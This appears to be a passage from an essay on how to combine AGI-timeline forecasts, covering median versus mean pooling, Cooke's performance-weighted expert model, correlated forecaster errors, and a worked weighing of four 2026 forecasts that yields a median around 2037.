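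Pooling also helped in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, although it did no better than extending the current trend. Pooling cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Experts and superforecasters both thought AI's rapid gains on mathematics tests were unlikely, so no average of their forecasts would have made those gains look likely.

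### How pooling changed the researcher survey

Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey of AI researchers used the median instead of the mean and merged the answers about HLMI (every task) with those about FAOL (every occupation), giving each question equal weight. The table shows the two changes separately. Its third row is a rough linear interpolation between the published points, and the other rows come from AI Impacts.

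| Question and pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, mean | About 2037 | Late 2070s | Long after 2110 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's central date of 2073 is later than the well-known 2047, and nearly all of the difference comes from merging the questions. He notes that his method barely moves the 50% year of either question on its own, so someone who thinks HLMI is the better question has no reason to replace 2047 with 2073.

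Using the median instead of the mean mainly affects the ends of the curve. It moves the 20% date about eleven years later and the 80% date decades earlier, so the researchers as a group look far more certain. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 above 60%, but a minority that size has little influence on a median. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same answer in both directions.

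He could not use the geometric mean of odds because many researchers had answered 0% or 100%. When he capped extreme answers at 10% and 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean is therefore a bit like refusing to believe anyone who is more than 90% sure. He considered this too severe for a survey that asked people to name the years for 10% and 90% probability.

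### Weighting people by their record

Equal weights make sense when nobody knows whose judgement is better. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s, is meant to identify the better judges. Governments and researchers have used it to assess nuclear safety, the melting of ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

Each expert first answers calibration questions from their own field that the organisers can already answer or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that two scores determine the expert's weight. The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, measures how plausible the expert's hits and misses would be if the stated probabilities were right. If each range really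 had a 90% chance of containing the true value, an expert would miss six or more of ten questions only about once in 7,000 attempts, so an expert who misses that many gets almost no weight. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges wide enough to contain almost any answer.

Many experts do badly. *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

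Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions in each study and scored the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. An earlier analysis, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found the same in 26 of 33 studies. In both, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but gave much narrower ranges. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. Members differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, which suggests that some experts really are better than others.

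The benefit for best guesses was smaller. Averaging the experts' medians gives a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance-weighted distributions do and 1.46 times as large as equally weighted ones do. Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth. Cooke invented the method he was testing, though he has made the data public.

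Nobody can apply the classical model properly to AGI. Its calibration questions must require the same kind of judgement as the question being forecast, and no forecast of a machine that can do most human work has resolved in a way that shows which of today's forecasters are more accurate. The obvious substitutes are questions about test scores, company revenue and other outcomes that people can check within a year or two.

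Short-range accuracy seems to be a poor substitute for a long-range track record. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Those views were about catastrophe, not AGI dates, and most of the questions weren't about AI. But in AI Digest's survey, people who gave early HLMI dates were also about as accurate as those who gave late ones. If accuracy doesn't vary with the date someone gives, weighting by accuracy won't move the pooled date in any particular direction.

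The next useful evidence from that tournament should arrive in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI existed, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. Years without AGI can count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly sure it would come early, but they do little to distinguish between forecasters who thought that unlikely.

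### Why a thousand forecasters can count as three

The size of a survey matters less than it seems to. Suppose every forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

If n forecasters' errors each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of their average forecast has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. If the forecasters were independent, it would be σ² ÷ n. The group's average therefore has the same error variance as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters.

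| Number of forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, averaging 1,000 forecasts, or even a million, is about as accurate as averaging three independent ones. The effective number of independent forecasts cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Adding one forecaster who relies on different evidence can therefore improve the average more than adding another thousand who read the same news.

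We can't measure r for AGI dates because we don't know the forecasters' errors. Cooke and colleagues mention research on their older panels that found very few experts with strongly correlated errors. AI forecasters probably have more correlated errors. Nearly all of them underestimated the same test scores in 2025, and in November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their dates after reading one METR report.

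### A worked weighing

The following example applies these ideas to five current forecasts. Two of them, from LEAP's experts and superforecasters, come from the same questionnaire and have medians only three years apart, so the example uses the experts' curve for both. Several steps rely on untested assumptions, and the example is meant to show which of them matter.

Before forecasts are combined, they have to refer to the same milestone. Here, that milestone is the first AI, whether or not it is on sale, that at least matches strong professionals at practically all non-physical work. Some probability is left for this never happening.

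In November 2026, the **AI Futures Project** gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that matches top experts before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The example takes the middle of that range, 50%, and supposes that the chance would reach 75% by the end of 2030. It then allows a 20% chance that governments or companies delay such AI past that date, which leaves 60%. The 75% and 20% figures are guesses.

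In December 2026, the Metaculus median for the harder checklist was April 2030. If the uncertainty around it has kept the proportions it had in October 2025, the cumulative probability reaches 55% by the end of 2030. The checklist is harder than the common milestone because it includes a robot, but easier because it doesn't require the ability to do a job. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the dates here are unadjusted.

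**LEAP, April and May 2026.** The panel's milestone has a cost limit and needs a majority vote, so the example moves its dates five years earlier. It then multiplies the probabilities by 0.8, because panelists gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Omitting the five-year shift would lower the final result for 2050 by less than three points.

**AI researchers, 2023.** This is the only forecast for which anyone has measured wording effects. The published curves already average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings. The example also averages HLMI and FAOL, which both include physical work. For that reason, and because the answers are three years old, these probabilities are probably too low.

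| Forecast | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Metaculus | 55% | 76% | 85% | 92% |
| LEAP | 10% | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| AI researchers | 11% | 18% | 25% | 35% |

Older forecasts are left out, including the 2022 superforecaster estimates and the 2023 Samotsvety estimate that 80,000 Hours reviewed, because people with similar skills have since made forecasts with much more information. Company leaders' forecasts are also left out, because the AI Futures Project's latest dates already depend heavily on data from inside one of those leaders' companies.

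The AI Futures Project and Metaculus forecasters both follow the latest test results and METR's reports closely. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the two forecasts count as 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 independent forecasts, so each gets a weight of 0.625. LEAP gets a weight of 1, and the AI researchers get 0.5 because of their survey's age and contradictory answers. Since these groups rely on different accounts of how AI will develop, the mean of probabilities is the most suitable rule for combining their forecasts.

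The result is a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 56% by 2040 and 66% by 2050, with a median of 2037. That is roughly a one-third chance before 2031, one third between 2031 and 2050, and one third later or never.

Other weights are just as easy to defend.

| Weights | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 32% | 66% | 2037 |
| Equal weight for all four rows | 34% | 67% | 2036 |
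| AI Futures Project and Metaculus count as a single forecast, and the other two count fully | 26% | 59% | 2043 |
| 80% on the AI Futures Project and Metaculus, because most other forecasters have recently been too slow | 48% | 84% | 2031 |
| 80% on LEAP and the AI researchers, because early AGI dates have failed for decades | 20% | 53% | 2048 |

The median moves by 17 years depending on whether someone puts more trust in the record since 2021 or since the 1950s. The pooling rule matters much less. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds also gives a median of 2036, although it raises the probability of AGI by 2050 from 67% to 76%. None of these results allows for an error that all the groups share, such as an obstacle nobody has noticed, so the true uncertainty is wider.

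### Incompatible models in one number

The four rows form two clusters, one giving AGI a better than even chance by 2030 and the other about one in ten. A median of 2037 is a compromise between them, and nobody's account of AI development leads to it. Someone who prepared for AGI in 2037 would be too late if AI soon speeds up its own development, and probably too early if progress depends on slow learning from the outside world.

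The main objection to pooling AGI dates is that the forecasts can rest on incompatible assumptions. Averaging two thermometer readings is useful because both measure the same temperature, but averaging a model in which AI research compounds with one in which it doesn't gives a date that describes neither outcome. A pooled probability curve is better than a pooled median in this respect because it keeps some probability on both outcomes, but readers still can't tell which assumptions produced which part of the curve.

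Sarma and colleagues accordingly advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to plan around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat early AGI the same way. They also recommend deciding in advance which events should change the plan, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Either would mean the assumptions behind the later dates need revising.

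Scenario planning doesn't remove the need for weights, however. A ministry with a fixed budget has to divide it between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2050, and any division implies a view of how likely each is. But many decisions need only a rough probability. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. A passenger would stay off it whether the right figure was 20% or 48%, which are the lowest and highest chances of AGI by 2030 in the table of weights above. Both figures also lead to the same choice about a precaution that is cheap compared with the harm it prevents. They may lead to different choices about an expensive commitment that is useful only if AGI comes early, and in that case the decision depends on the weights.
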